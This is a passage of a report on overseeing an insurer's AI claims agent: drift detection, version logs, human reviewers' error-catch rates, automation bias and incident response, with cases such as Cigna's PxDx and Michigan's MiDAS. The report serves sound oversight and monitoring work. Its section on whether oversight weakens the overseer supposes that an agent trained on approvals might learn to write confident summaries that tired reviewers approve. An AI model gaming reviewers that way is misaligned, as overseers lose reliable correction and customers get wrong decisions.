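The CUSUM detects a small rise much faster than the other chart but is no better at detecting a sudden large one, so it makes sense to run both on the same audit results. Eight months is still a long time to wait for a signal, though, and splitting the results by claim type works far better than either chart for detecting the water-damage fault.

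Cordier and colleagues also adjust for risk, so that a surgeon who takes on difficult patients doesn't trigger an alarm for that reason alone. An insurer can do the same by calculating the expected errors from each month's mix of claims. It should also keep the unadjusted error rate on the dashboard, because if a storm brings harder claims and the agent gets more of them wrong, more households get the wrong decision even if the agent hasn't changed.

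### Drift and the record of versions

Drift is a change over time in the claims, the rules or the agent that alters how well the agent performs. New models and prompts usually have a release date, policy wordings have a start date, and storms are easy to see. Changes in fraud are harder to detect, because people who learn which invoices the agent accepts will quietly send more of them.

The mix of claims can change without changing the agent's error rate. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a program that predicts blood test results for emergency patients. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its control limits, but the program's accuracy stayed within its own. A supervisor who sees an unusual mix of claims should therefore check the audited error rate for each type of claim before concluding that the agent is performing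 worse.

Drift also makes it hard to decide what to compare each month with. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that learn from one another in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. When the researchers fixed the chart's limits early on, it kept raising alarms about ordinary learning. These alarms stopped when the limits followed recent behaviour. The chart then easily caught an agent that the researchers made harmful quickly, but largely missed one that they made harmful slowly.

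A moving baseline can hide a slow rise in claims errors. If the insurer compares each month with the average of the previous three, an error rate that rises by 0.15 percentage points a month is never more than about 0.3 points above its baseline. The rate can go from 4% to 7.6% in two years without triggering an alarm. It seems safer to keep the baseline fixed and change it only by a written decision that names the cause and is approved by someone outside the claims unit.

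To find a cause, the insurer needs to know what was running when the agent decided each claim. The trace should record the versions of the model, prompt, policy wording and search tool, and the thresholds and triggers in force. Jarmak points out that a monitor calibrated last quarter can look the same from outside but send different cases to people, so each verdict needs a link to the monitor's settings. The audit should also record the versions of the model judge and the written definition of a correct decision. If the experts adopt a stricter definition in October, the error rate can rise even if the agent has not changed.

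The record has to be kept for each claim because two versions work side by side during a gradual release. Suppose the October audit finds 20 errors in 400 claims, or 5%, well within the limits. If the old model handled 300 of those claims and made 12 errors, and the new one handled 100 and made 8, their error rates are 4% and 8%. Eight errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, so the difference doesn't prove that the new model is worse, but it is a good reason to audit more of its claims before it gets the rest of the work.

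### Rewarding a low escalation rate

Managers like the escalation rate because it is available every morning and translates directly into staff costs. If they reward staff for lowering it, staff can do so most easily without improving the agent. The claims unit can lower the confidence the agent needs before it settles a claim alone, narrow the definition of an injury, discourage employees from escalating claims by hand, or tell the agent to sound more certain. Each change can be defended as removing needless reviews, so this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

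In the earlier example, cutting the rate from 30% to 25% saved 250 hours of review a month and produced 73 more wrong decisions. The saving would appear in the next bonus calculation, but the increase in errors would take well over a year, on average, to show up on the p chart.

Pay may also discourage people from stepping in. In the Taobao experiment, workers were paid the same for a chat the agent could handle whether they or the agent finished it, and the quality bonus applied only to other chats. A worker who took over a difficult conversation therefore spent extra time for no extra money. Wang and colleagues think workers made less effort with frustrated customers because those chats seemed beyond saving. The experiment didn't test different pay schemes, so the effect of pay is a guess.

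CHAP's sample rule for giving an agent more authority is better in one respect, because it requires how often the agent declines to decide to stay within an expected band. Abstaining too rarely therefore counts against the agent, as does abstaining too often. But the rule sets only a maximum for overrides, which an insurer could meet with reviewers who change nothing. An insurer that wants to reward a measure could use combined reliability at an agreed cost per claim, taken from the outside audit, which is harder to improve by hiding errors. The escalation rate is still useful for planning how many reviewers to have on duty.

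## Keeping human reviewers able to catch errors

The invented insurer reaches 94.8% combined reliability only because its reviewers correct 75% of the agent's wrong proposals. Researchers often assume a figure like this instead of measuring it. READY's developers assumed that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food-benefit payments, assumes 80%. Raising that figure from 60% to 100% in the simulation increased the number of jurisdictions that met the target through AI-only review from 17 to 21. An insurer that relies on review needs to know how often its own reviewers correct errors and notice when that rate falls.

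### What a lower catch rate costs

A full review at the invented insurer takes 30 minutes, so 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews, the insurer needs 12 or 13 people. Suppose the agent writes a summary of each claim, and management cuts the time per review to 12 minutes. The same reviews then take 600 hours a month, and the insurer needs five people.

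| Illustrative insurer, one month | Reviewers catch 75% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong proposals among 3,000 escalated claims | 920 | 920 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers miss | 230 | 460 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers spoil | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 240 | 470 |
| Wrong decisions on all 10,000 claims | 520 | 750 |
| Combined reliability | 94.8% | 92.5% |

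If the summaries are good enough to keep the catch rate at 75%, the insurer saves 900 hours without losing accuracy. If the catch rate falls to 50%, another 230 claims a month end with a wrong decision. At $40 an hour, the 900 hours are worth $36,000, or about $157 for each extra mistake. The average mistake in the insurer's accepted claims is $225, and mistakes on escalated claims are probably larger, so the extra mistakes seem to cost more than the summaries save when customers' losses are included.

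Reviews can also get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten them. If a storm doubles the month's claims to 20,000 and the agent escalates 36% of them, five reviewers have five minutes for each of the 7,200 reviews, unless the insurer lets the queue grow.

### How reviewers come to miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. A reviewer can follow wrong advice, such as by confirming a refusal that the agent wrongly recommends, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a fallen tree that the agent left out of its summary.

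Anchoring occurs when seeing a number or opinion first shifts a person's own judgment toward it. A reviewer who would have valued a damaged floor at $1,400 might settle on $1,000 after seeing the agent's figure of $900. Approval fatigue sets in when people approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Loss of skill is slower and affects reviewers who rarely work out a claim from the original documents any more.

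| Problem | Sign in the review data | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Audits find more wrong proposals that reviewers approved | The remaining errors are harder to spot |
| Anchoring | Reviewers' amounts are closer to the agent's than amounts set without seeing it | Reviewers found a good reason for the agent's figure |
| Approval fatigue | Late in a shift, reviews get shorter and overrides rarer | Easier claims reach reviewers later in the day |
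| Loss of skill | Accuracy on claims decided without the agent falls over several months | The claims or policy wordings have become harder |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests further signs, such as reviews taking no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

The override rate is hard to interpret alone because a manager might mistake weaker review for a better agent. The invented insurer's reviewers override 700 of 3,000 proposals when they catch 75% of the agent's errors, and 470 when they catch 50%. Overrides would also fall to about 470 if reviewers still caught 75% but the agent was wrong on only 613 escalated claims. About 163 wrong decisions would then remain, compared with 470 under the weaker reviewers. In an audit of 200 escalated claims, experts would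 find about 11 errors with the better agent and about 31 with the weaker reviewers.

### What experiments have measured

An insurer needs to know what share of wrong proposals reviewers correct. Recent experiments mostly measure something slightly different, so their percentages are easy to misread.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

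That doesn't mean the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, and the 38 cases leave out those where the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start. For example, the invented insurer's reviewers miss 230 errors in 3,000 reviews, which is 7.7% of the reviews but a quarter of the errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. The cadets' training and experience may explain the difference, but they didn't seem more likely to follow correct advice. The experiment couldn't show how often people miss a problem that the system fails to mention, which may be the more common mistake in claims processing.

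In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, a claims reviewer could open every document in the agent's file but never look up the customer's policy.

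A better interface may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People using the standard display of the agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

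An AI assistant can help people catch errors in work that resembles claims paperwork. In US debt-collection cases, a court can issue a default judgment against somebody who doesn't respond to the lawsuit if the creditor's documents meet certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking these requirements with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. People using it made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 48% fewer on the debtor's address.

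The assistant may have helped because it pointed reviewers to the passages that supported its answers. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but that they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check a link to the balance on a bank statement, but an argument that a leak was gradual is much harder to check, especially if the agent also chose the photographs.

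Claims reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than most people in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the other four all tested experts on work that matched their own. The studies that did find automation bias among experts doing familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of it. This is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages to claims reviewers, but four studies are too few to show that experienced reviewers are immune.

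### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can follow them. Most of its requests are fine, so the overseer learns to approve them quickly. The overseer also gets less practice at the work because the agent does it, but still has to handle the difficult cases and is now less prepared for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in industrial automation in 1983.

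The damage could also spread to the agent. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper raises it only as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a working agent.

Much of the evidence comes from other fields. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. The interviews show that experienced people take shortcuts, but showing that their abilities have declined would require testing the same people before and after a long period of overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on medical alerts and a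 study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a task even less similar to deciding whether an insurance policy covers a leak.

Claims review differs from overseeing a coding agent in ways that could make errors easier or harder to catch. A claims reviewer usually gets a finished proposal and doesn't have to follow the agent live, so they have less to keep track of. But a developer often sees the program fail, while a reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal may never hear about it. Reviewers probably also lose skill if they only ever see cases the agent has prepared, though the evidence doesn't support a specific rate.

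Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They partly agree that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but warn that explanations can themselves be wrong or anchor a reviewer's judgment. The experiments support both sides of this second point. The assistant for default judgments made people more accurate, while the new agent interface only made them faster and more confident.

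### What adjusters report

An analysis of employee reviews on Glassdoor, reported in Claims Journal (2026), found that 98% of claims adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. One Glassdoor reviewer complained that they often spent 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes "because supervisors don't verify anything".

For *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, Taylor (2026) interviewed Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer when it began using AI to take first reports. Jackson described a sudden influx of misclassified claims that adjusters had to send to the right department. He also found invented details in claim summaries, sometimes only after he had repeated them to claimants or their lawyers. He still finds AI useful for simple tasks such as extending a car rental.

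The 98% figure covers only comments that mention AI, by people who chose to write a review, so it doesn't show what share of adjusters dislike AI. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), Glassdoor classified comments as positive or critical by whether they appeared under a job's "pros" or "cons", and a quarter of all reviews that listed AI as a con also mentioned layoffs. Adjusters had reason to worry, having lost 13,100 jobs in a year. Carrier Management (2026) attributes the hostility to fear of replacement, pressure to use the tools, and worse work or products. Only the complaints about quality relate directly to the agent's errors, and a supervisor should use them to decide where to check for mistakes.

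Distrust of AI may protect reviewers against automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. But a reviewer who dislikes the agent might also wrongly change more of its correct proposals, so the insurer has to measure both these changes and the errors that reviewers miss.

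Claims Journal reports that postings for entry-level adjusters have fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for the whole labour market. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warns that fewer junior hires could eventually leave insurers short of people who can handle complex losses. By contrast, Snape (2026), in *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*, reports that the claims chief at the insurer MSIG USA thinks AI could greatly speed up adjusters' development. That could happen if juniors use it to study more cases, but probably not if they mainly approve its answers.

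### Cigna's PxDx system

An older case from US health insurance shows how human review can become a formality. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one Cigna accepted for that treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said, "We literally click and submit," and put the time at ten seconds for 50 claims.

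According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 12 minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 60,000 hours. The doctors also received monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

If the former employees are right, missing evidence explains this better than automation bias does, because even an attentive doctor couldn't have recognised a wrong denial without the evidence in front of them. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer who read the medical record overturned it.

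Cigna says the reporting was full of errors and that PxDx is simple code matching, with no AI or algorithms. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and providers can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its doctors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims. These details help readers judge the scale of the process, but the statement doesn't include how long a review takes, and the 94% figure doesn't show whether the denials were right.

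In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He did not rule on whether the allegations were true. In August 2026, the two sides were still collecting evidence, with a trial set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

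### Measuring the catch rate

The invented insurer can calculate its reviewers' catch rate from its existing audit of 200 escalated claims, if it keeps the agent's original proposals. The agent will have been wrong on about 61 of those claims. If reviewers corrected 46, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. This estimate is precise enough to notice a fall to 50%, but not to compare individual reviewers. Each of the five would have handled only about 12 of the errors, and catching nine of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 91%.

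The insurer can get more data by adding invented claims with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. Reviewing a hundred of these claims a month takes 20 hours. If reviewers catch 75 of the mistakes, the interval for their catch rate is about 66% to 82%. The payment system has to block the invented claims so that no one is paid when a reviewer misses a mistake.

The main difficulty with planted errors is making them realistic. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that they can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. An extra zero in a payment is easier to spot than an outdated exclusion in an otherwise convincing file. The insurer should base planted errors on mistakes from past audits and compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors identified by audit. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 75% of the real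 ones, the planted ones are too easy.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The agent is now wrong on 31% of the claims that the invented insurer escalates, but errors could become rare as the agent improves. It is unknown whether a few planted claims would counter the effect in claims work.

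Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method, though they acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores on it. They suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. If the insurer instead uses missed errors to rank staff for bonuses, reviewers have an incentive to warn each other about claims that they suspect contain planted errors.

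### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's answer is one of the best-supported ways to keep them able to catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI. It doesn't eliminate it, because the experts in the pathology experiment also made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. It also gives the insurer a record of both opinions, so the insurer can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

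At the invented insurer, if reviewers decided each claim before seeing the agent's proposal, they would probably need the full 30 minutes instead of 12. Doing this for a random tenth of the escalated claims would add 90 hours a month. For the rest, reviewers could record only the cause of loss and the policy version before opening the proposal. They need the customer's original documents to do this, because the agent's file may contain the wrong clause, as it did in the water-damage fault.

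A second reviewer is likely to struggle with the same claims as the first, which limits how many more errors double review catches. If two reviewers each caught 75% of the errors independently, together they would catch almost 94%, leaving about 58 missed errors instead of 230. If the second catches only a third of what the first missed, about 153 remain. Either way, the second review takes another 600 hours. It therefore makes sense to save double review for decisions that are hard to undo, such as a refusal for suspected fraud, and to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

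Rotation moves people between reviewing and other work, or between claims with and without the agent's help. Unaided practice is meant to maintain reviewers' skill at deciding a claim from its documents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, but their recommendations are based on research on fatigue and skill loss, not on a trial in claims processing. Both measures take little enough time to try anyway. If each of the five reviewers decided ten claims a month without the agent, this would take 25 hours a month in total. An expert could check these decisions, and after a year the insurer would have 600 from which to judge whether skill was declining.

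Limits on time can mean shorter sessions or a minimum time per claim. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers were too small to do more than describe the results. Reviewers can meet a minimum time by leaving the claim open on the screen. Capping the number of claims per day and adding breaks seems better, though nobody has established the right cap for claims. With 120 review hours spread over 20 working days, each of the five reviewers would have to decide 30 claims a day.

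These measures don't help much if disagreeing with the agent takes reviewers too much effort or goes against their own interests. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer AI mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An insurer can therefore make an override as quick to enter as an approval, and ask for a short reason in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping oversight away from people who benefit when the agent's output is approved.

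Giving reviewers the authority to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic recommendations, reports that judges often override them. In one experiment, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. But only a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. The insurer should therefore protect reviewers' right to override and audit the results.

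It also needs enough reviewers to cover the extra time that overrides take. If each of the 700 monthly overrides takes 15 minutes on top of the 12-minute review, reviewers need another 175 hours, or about one and a half more people. With only five reviewers and no spare time, anyone who overrides the agent falls behind, and the easiest way to catch up is to approve the next few claims without reading them.

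## Stopping the agent, correcting past claims and returning it to service

When an insurer discovers a fault in its agent, it has to stop the agent from making more wrong decisions and correct those that customers have already received. In the water-damage fault described earlier, the agent applies an old exclusion to customers whose renewed policies cover hidden leaks. Suppose this fault begins at full strength on 1 July, as it would if most policies renewed that day. An audit split by claim type would very probably find it among July's claims, but the results take at least two weeks, so the insurer learns of the fault in mid-August. In those six weeks, at 350 a month, the agent has settled 525 water-damage claims without review and got about 210 of them wrong. The fault caused about 189 of these mistakes, all of them refusals, and the agent would have made the other 21 anyway.

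| Step | Who decides | When it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Supervisor | An expert has read the decisions and agrees that they are wrong |
| Limit the harm | Supervisor for one claim type or a lower value limit; head of claims for a full stop; central team for an attack | The payment and letter systems block the agent's decisions |
| Preserve the traces | Central team | Copies exist that nobody can edit or delete |
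| Find the cause | Supervisor and central team together | The explanation correctly predicts which other claims are wrong |
| Identify affected claims | Supervisor | The risk team has tested the list and found no gaps |
| Correct them | Head of claims, who provides the staff | Every household on the list has a new decision |
| Notify people | Complaints and compliance teams | Customers have received the news, as have any authorities entitled to it |
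| Return to service | Head of risk | The agent has passed a test on fresh claims |

These steps overlap, and the supervisor should limit the harm before anyone has confirmed the alarm. Taking water damage claims away from the agent for a week requires about 40 hours of review if the alarm is false, while leaving them with the agent for another week means about 29 more wrongful refusals if the alarm is real. That difference is a good reason to let the supervisor narrow the agent's authority alone, on the evidence of a few bad letters, but to require someone outside the claims unit to restore it. Someone on duty at night and at weekends also needs the power to narrow the agent's authority.

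### Four ways to limit the harm

Stopping the agent completely is expensive, though it is the obvious response. The table compares it with three other responses over two weeks, assuming each review takes 30 minutes. If the insurer did nothing, the fault would cause about 63 wrongful refusals in that time.

| Illustrative measure, two weeks | Extra claims for reviewers | Extra hours | Wrongful refusals that continue |
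|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent completely | 3,500 | 1,750 | None |
| Let the agent propose, but review every claim | 3,500 | 1,750 | About 16 |
| Give all water-damage claims to people | 175 | 88 | None |
| Let the agent settle only claims under $500 | 500 | 250 | About 54 |

The reviewers normally decide 1,500 claims in two weeks. If the insurer gives them another 3,500 and hires nobody, they would need almost five weeks to clear the backlog, even if no other claims needed review. Some of the households waiting would have no heating or no usable kitchen. During a full stop, the agent would also no longer prepare files for the claims that reviewers already handle, so those might take longer too. A full stop makes sense when nobody can tell which claims are affected, when the fault involves payments that the insurer can't recover, or when an attacker may be controlling the agent.

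Sending everything to review creates the same backlog, and it is less safe than it sounds because the reviewers start from a file that contains the old clause. The table's figure of 16 refusals is based on reviewers catching their usual 75% of wrong proposals, which is probably optimistic for this fault.

A lower value limit works well if the agent makes mistakes mainly on large claims, but this fault doesn't depend on a claim's value. The figure of 54 assumes that six in seven water-damage claims are under $500, as with other claims. Water-damage claims are probably larger than average, so the limit might stop more of the refusals than this assumption implies, but it would also send reviewers hundreds of claims unrelated to water.

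Taking the one claim type away from the agent stops the fault at a twentieth of the cost of stopping the agent entirely, provided that reviewers look up each customer's policy themselves. But if the agent sorts the claims, it may file a leak behind a dishwasher under "accidental damage" and go on refusing it. The block should therefore cover any claim whose report, photographs or repair quote mention or show water, even though this will include some claims of other types.

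### Preserving the evidence and finding the cause

Engineers will want to repair the search tool at once, but the central team should first copy the tool's settings and document index, the model, the prompt and the policy records as they stood. It should also copy the traces, including the full text of every document the agent retrieved, and switch off any automatic deletion of old traces. Without the original settings and index, nobody can later check what the tool would have returned for a particular policy. Rerunning the agent on an old claim is a poor substitute, because it may take different steps. Huo and colleagues note that reproducing a failure requires engineers to control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current testing tools give them little help with this.

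A proposed cause should predict which claims the agent got wrong. If the old wording caused the errors, the agent should have decided slow leaks correctly for customers who hadn't renewed and wrongly for those who had. The supervisor can check 20 claims of each kind. If the agent also got many of the unrenewed policies wrong, there is another fault, or the explanation is mistaken.

An agent can have more than one fault at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, got worse for some users in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, all of which the company had dealt with by 20 April. According to the technology site LeadDev, the first came on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" so that it would respond faster. The second was a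 bug that, from 26 March, made the agent discard its reasoning history mid-session. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction that limited the agent's text between tool calls to 25 words. This measurably reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

Each change affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An engineer who only restored the reasoning effort would have fixed a real fault but left the bug running. This evidence comes from coding rather than claims work, and it is a company's account of its own failure, but companies have little reason to invent mistakes like these. The 25-word limit is perhaps the most useful example for an insurer, because a manager who asks for shorter letters probably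 doesn't expect the agent's claims decisions to get worse and wouldn't think to test for it.

### Finding the start date

Complaints are a bad guide to when a fault began. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but that the company couldn't easily distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. An insurer would probably wait longer for complaints to reveal a fault, because a household may not question a refused claim for months, whereas a programmer sees bad code the same day.

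Version logs are a much better way to find what started the fault. The central team lists every change to the model, prompt, policy wordings, search tool and triggers, with the time it took effect. It then goes through the water-damage claims by date and compares the version of the clause in each trace with the version on the customer's policy record. Suppose the new wording took effect on 1 July, a new prompt on 9 July and a new model on 22 July, and the earliest mismatch is on a claim from 2 July. The new prompt and model can't have started the fault, although they may have made it worse.

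The review should then cover past claims from 1 July onwards. ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, expects a firm's review to go back to the date on which the firm reasonably suspects the failure first occurred and caused a customer loss. It found that some firms' policies could inappropriately shorten this period. For instance, an insurer that counted from the first complaint might start in September and leave out everyone whose claim it refused in July.

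If policies renew throughout the year instead of on one day, the fault takes longer to detect. The start date is still 1 July, so an alarm in December could mean checking almost six months of claims. An insurer that hasn't recorded versions for each claim can check claims from the earliest date the fault was possible. It will re-decide some claims needlessly but won't miss anyone affected.

### MiDAS, a system corrected late

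Michigan corrected automated decisions on unemployment benefits years after it made them. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, followed fixed rules, known as logic trees, that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had supplied. It wasn't a language-model agent. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

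The agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. When the software found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's benefit claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, was judged by default to have committed fraud. So were people who ticked certain answers, even if they also said they hadn't meant to give false information, because the software couldn't judge intent. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person didn't appeal or pay, it took the money from tax refunds and wages.

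The policy director, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Another warning was the backlog of appeals, with more than 26,000 waiting for a judge by April 2015. The state's auditor found that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Appeals aren't a random sample of fraud findings, but a figure that low should have led someone to check a random sample.

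The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions in about August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then the system had been running for nearly two years, and she could have changed it at any time while in office. The head of the unit that collected the money could not stop collection and said she didn't know about the error rate. Her staff spoke to claimants by phone every day but had to tell those with questions about the decision itself to hang up and call another number.

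Switching off the decisions didn't stop the consequences of earlier ones. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, while the matter was unresolved, and declared its own findings void that September. It went on collecting from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016, eleven months after the switch-off. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement, so her case shows how long collection continued, but not that the debt was wrong. At an insurer, a pause also has to cover the consequences of earlier decisions, such as a premium increase that follows a refusal or a fraud marker on a customer's record.

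The state reviewed the old cases under a court settlement. By August 2017, it had checked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved staff to some extent. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The better-known reversal rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported, covers only a first batch of just over 20,000 computer-only cases.

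The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they weren't entitled but hadn't intended fraud, so these figures don't mean that 44,000 people owed nothing. The 85% and 44% rates may also differ partly because different kinds of case reached staff. Still, a reversal rate of 44% is very high for work that people had looked at. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in 2020 that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software. That may be part of the reason, since human review adds little if the reviewer has to follow the faulty rule.

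The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency caused much of the damage by averaging people's wages over a whole quarter. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals by reason, and 72% of them involved this averaging. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the weeks on benefits. Anyone who had worked in payroll could have spotted the error by reading a few files.

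Correction was slow even after the review. In February 2019, about 500 people still hadn't claimed their refunds (Michigan Governor's Office, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), more than ten years after the system went live.

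The MiDAS records survived, and they had the word "batch" beside each step that the system had taken automatically. A state witness thought that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the log had "batch" beside the key steps, which happened within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An insurer's traces should make it just as easy to tell, years later, whether a person decided a claim.

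### Finding and correcting the affected claims

If Michigan had corrected only the cases that people appealed, it would have dealt with 4,955 of almost 68,000, about 7%. The invented insurer would do little better by waiting for complaints. The exclusion quoted in its refusal letters is real, so a customer would have to compare the letter with the renewed policy to see the mistake. Even if a fifth of the 210 households complained, 168 would be left with a wrong decision.

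The insurer should therefore decide all 525 claims again. At 12 minutes each, this takes 105 hours. Twelve minutes is realistic only because the reviewers know what to look for and most of the facts are already on file. If they needed the full 30 minutes, the work would take more than 260 hours.

The order of review matters more than the total hours, because nearly all of the 189 refusals that the fault caused are among the roughly 225 slow-leak claims the agent refused in the six weeks. Reviewers can decide those first, in 45 hours. The remaining 300 claims take another 60 hours and will yield only about 21 ordinary mistakes, but reviewing them seems worth the time because it would also reveal any damage that the explanation of the fault failed to predict.

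The list is still incomplete. Reviewers decided some water-damage claims themselves, using files that contained the old clause, and may have confirmed refusals they should have overturned. Other customers may have given up when the agent told them that their policy excluded slow leaks. Under ASIC's *RG 277* (2022), a guide to compensating customers for past failures, firms test the scope of a review after they identify the affected customers. The risk team could do this by checking 100 randomly chosen claims from just outside the list, such as water damage in June or accidental damage in July. If it finds no mistakes of this kind, the true rate among all claims in that group is probably below 4%.

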